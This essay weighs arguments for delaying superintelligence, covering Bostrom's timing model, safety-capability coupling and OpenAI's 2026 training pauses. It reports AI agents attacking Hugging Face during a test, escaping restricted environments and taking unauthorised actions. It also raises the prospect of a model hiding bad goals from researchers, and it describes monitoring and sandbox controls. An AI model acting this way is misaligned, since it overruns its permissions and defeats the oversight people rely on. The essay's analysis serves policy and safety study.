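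The four years end in July 2027. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had yet solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree", according to Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* The article also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

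Giving OpenAI's target an even chance in 2023 implied a rate of about 0.17 a year. At that rate, there was about an 11 per cent chance of a solution in the eight months that remained in November 2026. Without the original team, even 11 per cent looks too high, unless AI systems have begun to do the research faster than the team could have.

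## Weighing the benefit of delay against its cost

Agar compares the remaining risk from AI to the risk of a heart attack on a morning jog, and argues that fear of "very improbable negative outcomes" shouldn't delay AI's benefits.

Suppose a jog has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a woman who can expect to live another 40 years. On average, that risk shortens her life by a millionth of 40 years, or about 21 minutes. If the exercise adds more than 21 minutes to her life expectancy, she gains by going. This reasoning is sound, but we can't use it to work out how large the risk from AI is. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put that risk at 10 per cent.

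The comparison also leaves out timing. A jogger with chest pains can see a doctor first and jog next week. She loses little by waiting, and the doctor may find a condition that would have killed her. Whether to delay AI research likewise depends on how much risk the delay would remove and what we would lose in the meantime.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate both the benefit and the harm of delay. Readers of his 2014 book may be surprised that he argues people now alive could gain by accepting a far greater risk than Agar defended. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

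### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He takes the person-affecting view, so he counts only people now alive, who can expect about 40 more years on average. He supposes that if the launch goes well, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies immediately.

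If the risk of disaster is *x*, launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent.

These limits depend heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure, which lowers the limit to 33 per cent. The limit also falls if few people get the treatment. If one person in a hundred could expect to live another 1,400 years and the rest stayed at 40, the average remaining life expectancy would be about 54 years and the limit about 25 per cent.

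Bostrom calls the estimate of 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. That is fair if a superintelligence can cure ageing, but past forecasts about cancer are a reason to be careful about assuming it can.

### How long to wait

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of launching later, when safety work has made the launch less dangerous. Bostrom looks for the best time to launch, assuming that somebody can choose it, whereas in the race formula the danger arrives whether or not anyone is ready. "Launch" here means deployment, so Bostrom's model concerns delaying deployment while safety research continues.

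Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let *p*₀ be the risk of disaster if the launch happened today, and let *r* be the rate of safety progress, the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes. After *t* years the risk is *P* = *p*₀e⁻ᵏᵗ, where *k* = −ln(1 − *r*). Finally, let *S* be the share of people now alive who are still living at the time of launch. A person's expected remaining years are then

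*E* = (1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + *S*(1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch and surviving it, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is that some people die who would have survived the launch, at a rate of *m*₀(1 − *P*) a year. The benefit is that the risk falls, at a rate of *kP* a year, and people also live through the extra time, which adds *m*₁ when we measure it as a fraction of 1,400 years. At the best moment to launch, the cost equals the benefit, so *m*₀(1 − *P*) = *kP* + *m*₁. Solving for *P* gives the risk at which to launch:

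*P*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

If today's risk is already below *P*\*, waiting costs more than it gains. Otherwise the best wait is ln(*p*₀/*P*\*)/*k* years.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. In the first year, the work lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Over that year 2.5 per cent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. The benefit of waiting shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the loss after 9.4 years, when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent.

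By then about 21 per cent of the people now alive have died. But each person's chance of living to see the launch and surviving it has risen from 50 to 64 per cent, and life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

The table gives more cases. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column comes from the formula for *P*\*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
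|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Anyone who follows the model will eventually launch, because the rule sets a level of risk to wait for and the risk keeps falling. If the recommended wait is three years today, it will be two years next year. One reader had worried that it would still be three years next year, and that the launch would therefore never happen.

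### Why expecting a solution can be a reason to wait

In the model, if safety work achieves nothing, it is best to launch immediately even at a risk of 80 per cent, because people would die during the wait and the risk would not fall. If safety work is very fast, the best wait is only a year or two, because most of the risk is gone by then. The best wait is longest when safety work proceeds at a speed between these extremes. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if a year's work removes more than about 2.3 per cent of the remaining risk, and the best wait peaks at a little under ten years when it removes 7 or 8 per cent.

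People who expect to solve the control problem quickly have little reason for a long delay, but a short one can still be extremely valuable. If the risk again starts at 50 per cent, the best delay adds about 210 years to life expectancy when safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, about 530 when it removes half, and about 630 when it removes nine-tenths.

Agar treats a rational expectation of a solution as a reason not to delay. Bostrom's model challenges this, because in it the same expectation is often a reason to wait for the solution. People who think that safety work is hopeless and that the risk is below 97 per cent have the clearest reason to launch immediately.

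Agar can reply that delaying AI research would also delay the solution, which is his fourth premise. Suppose safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year while AI research continues, but only 2 per cent once it stops. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, it's then worth delaying deployment for 9.4 years, but stopping research isn't worthwhile at all. His case against delaying research therefore depends much more on the coupling between safety and capabilities than on whether we can expect a solution. (Bostrom himself expects safety work to go fastest after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely.)

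The model gives more support to Agar's case against delay when the risk is low. At a risk of 1 per cent, waiting isn't worthwhile even if safety work removes 90 per cent of the risk each year. At 10 per cent, the survey's median estimate, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes at least about 20 per cent of the risk each year. So on these assumptions, someone with a fairly typical view of the danger could reasonably oppose delay.

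### How much the assumptions matter

The next table shows the waits that result from changing one or more assumptions in the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The first four come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last two come from applying its rule to different figures.

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Original example | 9.4 years |
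| People discount the future by 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same again, but each extra year of life is worth less than the last | 8.4 years |
| No discount, and life expectancy after launch is 60 years | 19.5 years |
| No discount, and people die at today's actual rate | About 20 years |

A person who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year values each year 3 per cent less than the one before it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years at full value, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never choice therefore drops from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. In the timing rule, the discount rate is added to the other terms in the denominator, so *P*\* falls from 18.6 per cent to 15.1 per cent.

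Discounting the future makes a much larger difference when safety work is slow. If the risk is 50 per cent and work removes only 1 per cent of it a year, a person who doesn't discount the future should launch immediately, while one who discounts it at 3 per cent should wait 29 years. Neither choice is obviously unreasonable.

Discounting can also shorten the wait. If life after launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 per cent reduces the best wait in the example from 7.7 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

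The fourth row allows for caution. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. Someone who feels this way values the first extra decades of life more than later ones. With the degree of caution Bostrom takes from studies in health economics, the wait is 8.4 years and the launch happens at a risk of about 21 per cent, which many cautious people would still find appalling.

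The original wait roughly doubles if life expectancy after launch is 60 years, because people have less to gain from the launch and so lose less with each month of delay. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence will cure ageing therefore has more reason to accept a delay in its deployment.

The last row corrects Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The current rate can be this low even if people have 40 years left on average, because most of their deaths will come decades from now.

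The model therefore overstates the death rate in the early years of waiting by a factor of about three. At the actual death rate, the example's launch threshold drops to 6 per cent and the wait grows to about 20 years. That is a little too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the right figure is probably nearer 20 years than nine. For people who put the risk at 10 per cent, the correction means that waiting becomes worthwhile once safety work removes about 6 per cent of the risk a year, instead of 20 per cent.

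How long a person should want to wait also depends on how long they have left to live. In the example, a person with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and a person with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom points out that many moral theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. He thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

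Bostrom considers a view that would favour the young, that living much beyond seventy adds little to an already full life. If so, an early launch would offer less and threaten young people more, so the best wait would be considerably longer. He rejects this view because he thinks the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with old age are the main reason we undervalue extra years. A superintelligence that restored people's health would remove much of that reason.

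Medicine might also make great progress without superintelligence. If it reduced the death rate to 1/1,400, the numerator in Bostrom's rule would be zero, and people who didn't discount the future could wait until the risk had almost vanished. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. He imagines a treatment that reduces age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, which might make it sensible to wait 50 years before launching.

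A critic on the forum LessWrong complained that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is reasonable, since the paper models much else in detail. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI might speed it up before anyone builds a superintelligence. Another reader suggested preserving the brains of people who die during the wait, in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing preservation methods work, but hardly anyone uses them.

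### Counting people who do not yet exist

All these calculations leave out future generations. On the impersonal view, a superintelligence that kills everyone also prevents all future lives, and counting those lives changes the answer far more than anything in the table.

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom made the classic case for accepting delay if it reduces existential risk. A civilisation spread across the galaxies could support an enormous number of happy lives, so each year of delay wastes resources that could have supported more of them. But those resources will last for billions of years. Ten million years is only 1 per cent of a billion, so a delay that long would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. As Bostrom now summarises the paper, very long delays can in theory be best from the impersonal view if they lower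 existential risk.

On this impersonal view, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because new generations replace the old. The main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might end humanity first. If the chance of that is *b* a year, the timing rule becomes to launch when the risk from AI falls to *b*/(*b* + *k*). Suppose *b* is 0.1 per cent, as an illustration. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait is then about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is 0.9 per cent. If safety work removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best wait on the impersonal view is about 170 years, while under Bostrom's model it is best to launch today.

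Few people hold either view in its pure form, so a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated what would happen if people now alive gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people maximise their own life expectancy, at about 1,120 years, by waiting eight months. If they accepted 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. In every case in Bostrom's original table, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years.

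This calculation shows that the recommendation to hurry depends on giving future people almost no weight. People who give them even a modest weight, as most parents presumably do, should accept a much longer delay in deployment when safety work is making real progress.

Haggstrom objects strongly to Bostrom's decision to leave future people out. He thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing that analysis now and postponing the one that includes them to a future that may never come, even if Bostrom was only working out what one moral view implies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also objects that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on immortality. If a medieval king had had an elixir with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 per cent chance of killing them all, the now-or-never rule would have required him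 to use it, because it offered 70 expected years, more than the 40 people could expect without it.

Bostrom replied on the forum that it's worth finding out what the person-affecting view implies because it may be one component of a more plausible view, though he doesn't claim it is correct. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

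Habryka is right about that difference, although the evidence of what people want is mixed. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom's reply seems good enough to justify publishing the paper, since we can't weigh a moral view against others without knowing what it recommends. But he doesn't mention in the paper's most quotable lines, including the comparison with surgery, that they depend on that view. Jan Kulveit, another critic, predicted that people would quote these lines as a general case for speed, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

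The AI researcher Matthew Barnett challenged the impersonal case for delay in a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that a superintelligence that replaced us might build a civilisation of its own, whose members could have experiences and preferences that matter as much as ours, whereas supporters of delay usually treat an AI takeover like an asteroid strike that leaves nobody behind. Utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is, would then need a reason to think that the human future would be much better. Supporters of delay might answer that they prefer humans. Barnett replies that anyone partial to humans should also care about those now alive, who would die during the delay.

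The first part of this challenge is correct in principle but probably changes the answer only a little. If an AI civilisation would on average be a quarter as valuable as a human one, the best wait in the impersonal example above falls from 38 years to 35. The AI civilisation would have to be 95 per cent as valuable as ours to bring the wait down to about nine years. That figure looks much too high, because nobody knows whether the machines would feel anything.

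The second part is even weaker, because caring about humanity doesn't commit us to favouring the present generation. Many people would give up some years of their own lives so that their grandchildren could grow up. Barnett does show, however, that supporters of delay can't rely only on the size of the future, but also have to explain what would be lost if machines inherited it.

### What people want and who should decide

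A patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, and she may refuse it for any reason. Kulveit objects that Bostrom's comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and has a social planner decide for her. People want things that a count of healthy years doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that patients can decide for themselves and still benefit from somebody working out the odds. He also thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people would wait longer for their grandchildren's sake and young people would accept a shorter wait for their grandparents' sake.

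Haggstrom doubts that Bostrom's numbers reflect what people want. He expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's numbers, even with his allowance for caution, permit a launch at a risk of 21 per cent, which is far higher. People may not have thought clearly about how much they would value a very long life, but Haggstrom considers that a poor excuse for overruling them about their own deaths.

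Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* based an objection on one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says the risk can stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The commenter compared a launch that has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill a random 97 per cent of people and give the rest very long lives. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases. The second is plainly monstrous, but it leaves people who could rebuild, so the first seems even worse.

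Bostrom answered that the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. This defence might suit a government that decides not to ban AI, but it is much less use to a company that deploys a superintelligence, because the company is doing more than allowing progress. Bostrom also noted that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives, which some regard as bad in itself, but it would be odd to prefer that everyone die for the sake of equality.

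The model also treats death as the worst outcome. One reader pointed out that a few powerful people who controlled a superintelligence might be able to keep everyone else in servitude forever. If such outcomes are possible and worse than death, the risk worth accepting is lower than in Bostrom's figures.

Haggstrom proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, though he concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which Haggstrom calls elitist. The omission is serious because the comparison with surgery gets much of its appeal from the patient's right to choose.

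Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. One commenter compared a government that holds back AI, and with it new medicines, to someone who points a gun at a surgeon to stop an operation. Another replied that people who miss out on a future cure have lost a benefit, but nobody has harmed them. In the gun comparison, the surgeon already knows how to perform the operation, but nobody yet has the cures or knows how to launch a superintelligence safely. Still, a woman with two years to live could fairly ask why other people's caution should decide whether she gets a chance of treatment. A vote of the kind Haggstrom wants would have to offer the world both choices and tell voters what they would probably lose under each.

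## Choosing what to delay and when to resume

Waiting makes us safer only if the risk falls in the meantime. Agar thinks it won't, because "any delay in progress predictably delays the solution" to the control problem. But delay also postpones the danger, since a superintelligence can't harm anyone until somebody builds it. Whether the solution comes before the superintelligence depends on which one the delay slows more, which in turn depends on how closely progress on safety is tied to progress on capabilities.

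### What coupling does to the odds

We can measure coupling with a number, *c*, which is 0 if safety work doesn't depend on AI progress and 1 if it depends completely on that progress. In the race formula, the solution arrives at a rate *s* and the danger at a rate *d*. If AI progress slows to a fraction *f* of its present pace, the danger's rate falls to *fd*. The independent part of safety work continues at its present pace and the rest slows to the same fraction *f*, so the solution's rate becomes *s*(1 − *c* + *cf*).

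With *s* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.2, the solution has a 33 per cent chance of coming before the danger. Halving the pace of AI reduces the danger's rate to 0.1. If *c* is 0, the solution's rate stays at 0.1 and its chance of coming first rises to 50 per cent. If *c* is 0.5, its rate falls to 0.075 and the chance is 43 per cent. If *c* is 1, both rates halve and the chance stays at 33 per cent.

So even if Agar is right about coupling, it doesn't follow that delay makes catastrophe more likely. Delay postpones both the solution and the danger, so the odds that the solution comes first stay the same. Waiting would still have other drawbacks, but Agar's objection isn't about those.

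Delay worsens the odds only if it slows safety work more than it slows progress toward dangerous AI. This could happen if AI advanced suddenly after a pause. Bostrom warns that if AI development stops while chips and algorithms keep improving, the computing power built up in the meantime could produce an explosive advance once the pause ends. People would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems.

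The table gives the chance that the solution comes first. The last column assumes the worst kind of leap, in which AI jumps to where it would have been without the stop on the day a five-year stop ends. Five years' worth of danger then arrives at once, and safety researchers never get to study the systems in between.

| Coupling | No delay | AI at half pace | Five-year stop | Five-year stop, then a leap |
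|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*c* = 0) | 33% | 50% | 60% | 47% |
| Half (*c* = 0.5) | 33% | 43% | 48% | 32% |
| Complete (*c* = 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 12% |

No developer could do five years' work in a day, so the last column is exaggerated. It still shows that a stop is worthwhile, even if it ends in a leap, when safety work doesn't depend on AI progress. If safety work depends completely on that progress, researchers get nothing done during the stop and have no time afterwards. Agar's programmers depend on it in this way, because they learn by correcting one clumsy generation after another. Anyone who accepts his account should therefore fear a stop that ends in a leap much more than a steady slowdown, such as the slower gains in capabilities that Amodei called for.

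### Can safety work start before the system exists?

Two years before Bostrom's book, Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, argued about whether anyone can work on safety before knowing how to build an AGI. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted people to speed up safety research and slow down research on capabilities. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, thought this was a mistake. His argument goes roughly as follows:

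1. An intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing power, so it has to adapt to its experience.
2. An adaptive system forms new goals from experience, and they need not follow from the goals its makers gave it.
3. Its makers can therefore shape its goals mainly by controlling its experience, which amounts to educating it.
4. Nobody can work out how to educate a system without understanding how it works.

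*Conclusion:* People who don't know how to build an AGI can't know how to make one safe.

Wang expected researchers to learn most of what they needed from "baby AGIs", as parents learn from their children. He didn't think this or anything else could guarantee safety.

Muehlhauser disputed the second step. He accepted that a system would change the goals it pursues as means to an end, but argued that it would have reason to protect its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops having them. He also denied that all safety work must wait. He argued that we can't tell a machine to do what people want until we know what that is, and that philosophers and computer scientists can study this now. He asked whether the principle that only more research on every related topic can bring safety means that scientists should try to make bird flu deadlier. Wang answered that nobody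 yet had the evidence to ask AI researchers to slow down.

A commenter on the dialogue noticed that Wang's argument applies to only half of Muehlhauser's proposal. If nobody can do useful safety work in advance, there is little point in funding it, but that doesn't justify hurrying to build a system that nobody knows how to make safe.

In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser said that engineers who write autopilot software need guarantees about what it will do, so they use a very different architecture from the one they would choose if they only wanted an easy solution. He suspected that the easiest route to AGI would be an enormous improvised mixture of methods. If a safe system has to be different from the start, progress on the easiest kind would bring the danger closer and might teach us little about how to build a safe one.

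Developers now have something like Wang's baby AGIs, and some of what they have learned supports him. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for a long time on difficult problems. When some staff began using it, it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI stopped using it and wrote new tests based on the failures. Nobody could have written those tests without running the model. According to OpenAI, models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

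But much of the safety work OpenAI did in 2026 needed no new model. Engineers have known for decades how to isolate untrusted software and disconnect a computer from the internet. Some safety work depends heavily on AI progress and some hardly at all, so a single value of *c* for the whole field is a rough average.

### Bostrom's phases

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sides with Wang to the extent of thinking that the best time for safety work comes once the real system exists. He divides the time before deployment into phases:

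- Phase 1 lasts until someone has an AGI that is ready to deploy. Researchers can study only its forerunners, so safety improves at a moderate rate.
- Phase 2a lasts weeks or months. Researchers can examine the actual system, increase its capabilities slowly while they look for faults, and get it to help them. Safety improves very fast.
- Phase 2b lasts about a year. Progress is still fast, but researchers have already found the easiest improvements.
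- Phase 2c lasts several years, with progress about as fast as in Phase 1.
- Phase 2d has no fixed end. Only very slow, fundamental research remains.

A short delay at the right time can reduce the risk more than a long delay at another time. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system first exists. The first three months of study halve it, the next year removes 30 per cent of what is left, and each later year removes 5 per cent of the remainder. The risk then falls from 20 per cent to 7 in the first 15 months, but only to 5.4 over the following five years. If an extra year of waiting in Phase 1 also removed 5 per cent of the risk, it would have reduced it only from 20 per cent to 19.

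Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, speeding up Phase 1 is best because people reach the productive months of Phase 2 sooner. Agar would probably welcome this conclusion, since Bostrom is recommending against slowing research, a position very different from the reputation his 2014 book gave him.

However, the rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. Bostrom's argument also assumes that the finished system is safe to study, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. If a system could do much greater harm, its makers might not have 15 months to examine it. A system that hides bad goals could also make Phase 2a look very productive by behaving better each time researchers corrected it.

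Time is also short because the leading developer is, by Bostrom's estimate, only a few months ahead of its rivals. It could probably complete Phase 2a on its own, but it would need its rivals to wait as well to complete Phase 2b. Racing through Phase 1 is therefore a good plan only if the developers can agree to slow down at the end of it.

### Research, training and deployment

Delaying AI could mean delaying deployment, large training runs or research, and each of these stops a different kind of harm.

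| What stops | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The public, from misuse and from mistakes on a large scale | Customers wait and the company loses sales | The system can still do harm inside the company or help to build its successor |
| Large training runs | Everyone, from systems that present safeguards can't contain | Computers stand idle, and safety researchers have no new models to study | Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI may leap forward when training resumes |
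| Research | Everyone, and for longer, because algorithms stop improving too | Medicine and other benefits come later, and so does much safety work | Outsiders can't easily see it, so it may continue in secret |

Delaying deployment does the least damage to safety research, because researchers can keep working on the system. Some safety research does depend on deployment. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that gradual deployment teaches developers things they wouldn't otherwise find out. But a company can learn a lot by deploying a model to a few hundred people instead of everyone.

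Large training runs are easier to police than research, because they need data centres that inspectors can visit. But the same ability keeps getting cheaper. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, and according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the company claimed that it matched GPT-6 Astra, then less than two months old, on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. These are the company's own figures, and price is an imperfect guide to computing power. Still, a government that limited the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the limit to get the same protection.

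A ban on research would deal with this problem, but it would be the hardest to enforce and would probably slow safety work the most. Agar's argument is therefore strongest against the kind of delay he opposes. Someone could accept all of it and still want to hold back a particular system until its makers had tested it properly.

### Delay by one company and delay by all

Suppose four equally advanced developers each contribute a quarter of the danger's rate of 0.2, and one of them stops. The danger's rate falls to 0.15, and if safety work continues as before, the chance that the solution comes first rises from 33 to 40 per cent. But suppose the company that stopped was also doing half of the world's safety research, and that this work needed its newest models. The solution's rate then falls to 0.05, and the chance drops to 25 per cent. A careful company that stops alone can therefore lower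 the chance that the solution comes first, if stopping reduces the solution's rate by a larger proportion than the danger's. It can avoid this by stopping its work on capabilities while continuing its safety research.

Bostrom nevertheless finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a rival catches up. But it lasts only as long as the company's lead, unless the company can persuade its rivals to stop too.

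A government can make every company in its territory wait, and for longer. Bostrom worries that it would exempt national security work. AI development would then move from civilian companies to the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less skill at alignment. He also expects a ban driven by popular hostility to AI to be more likely to last too long than one that officials introduced for practical reasons.

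An international agreement could close the military loophole if inspectors could check that everyone complied. Bostrom imagines a case in which the United States and China are level when dangerous systems come within reach. Both suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Some supporters of a halt would start developing controls on specialised AI chips now, so that governments will be able to stop if they decide to. The AI Futures Project's proposal to put off superintelligence until 2040 presumably needs something similar, because a single country could defeat the plan by ignoring it.

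Such an agreement could fail because enforcement is too weak, so that signatories cheat and AI development continues in the least cooperative countries. Strong enforcement has a different risk. If nobody anywhere can develop AI, a pause can become a permanent ban, and Bostrom fears that the enforcement apparatus could even lead to a global tyranny. Supporters of a treaty often overlook the danger of tyranny, though it seems much less likely under a short agreement about a few dozen enormous buildings than under a permanent ban on a branch of research.

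A pause can also come too early. Bostrom points out that if nothing terrible happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Pausing in Phase 1 carries this risk, but a government that has never stopped a training run may find it hard to stop one in an emergency.

### What happened when OpenAI stopped

Until 2026 most of this was speculation. That year OpenAI stopped or held back parts of its work several times.

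| What stopped | For how long | What OpenAI did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of a model for long tasks | Until some time before 20 July | Wrote tests based on its failures, improved its alignment and monitored whole tasks |
| Research runs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | From July, with some work resuming fairly quickly | Set up a more restricted way to run code and checked each kind of work |
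| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Training of the most capable models | From September to 1 October | Cut training off from the internet and had agents attack the barriers |

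In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI set out the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had already stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

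OpenAI used the time mainly to improve its barriers and its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. In the spring, OpenAI took far longer than that to stop its agents from exchanging messages. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

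OpenAI said that a significant number of research workloads remained on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and that it would move safety and alignment work first. So the pause interrupted some safety research, as Agar would predict, but the company chose the order in which work resumed. Coupling therefore depends partly on how people learn to make AI safe and partly on how they organise a pause, and a developer can reduce it by reserving computers for safety research.

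OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large training run restarted on 28 August. Within a month, another research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The August work had evidently left gaps. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses. In this case, more capable AI helped make AI safer, and repairing Brotli helped other people too.

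OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Hale (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. In November the company still gave it as an example of a model it was holding back. But it had released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes in its safety document as one of its two most capable models for cybersecurity. Holding back one model therefore delayed the public's access to more capable AI by a couple of months at most. That may have been long enough to correct the faults that worried OpenAI, but it had little effect on when somebody might build a superintelligence.

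None of these measures applied to other companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes from restricted environments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during its hacking tests. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved an OpenAI model. If every developer has the same problem, a pause at one deals with only part of it.

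The pauses show that a leading developer can stop. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" while its rivals continued. But it stopped for weeks, after its own agents had attacked another company, and it had a list of repairs that it knew how to make. The pauses don't show whether it would stop for years over a problem nobody knows how to solve.

### Conditions for starting again

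A delay with no condition for ending it amounts to a ban. If the developer alone decides whether it has met the condition, the delay may end whenever the developer wants. We should therefore ask of any proposed condition whether an outsider could tell that the developer had met it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". There is no such consensus now, since even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had yet solved alignment and monitoring well enough. It's much harder to tell when scientists do agree, because the statement doesn't specify what share of them must agree or which scientists count. The second condition is about who has the right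 to take the risk. A referendum or a series of polls could measure public support quite well, but that support would not be evidence that the risk is small.

Companies' own policies are more specific. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protections aren't enough to manage the risks. This leaves the developer to judge what is enough. OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level, as summarised by Help Net Security, is that the company must halt further development until it has *specified* safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Anyone who can see the specification can confirm that it exists, but a company can specify a safeguard that doesn't work.

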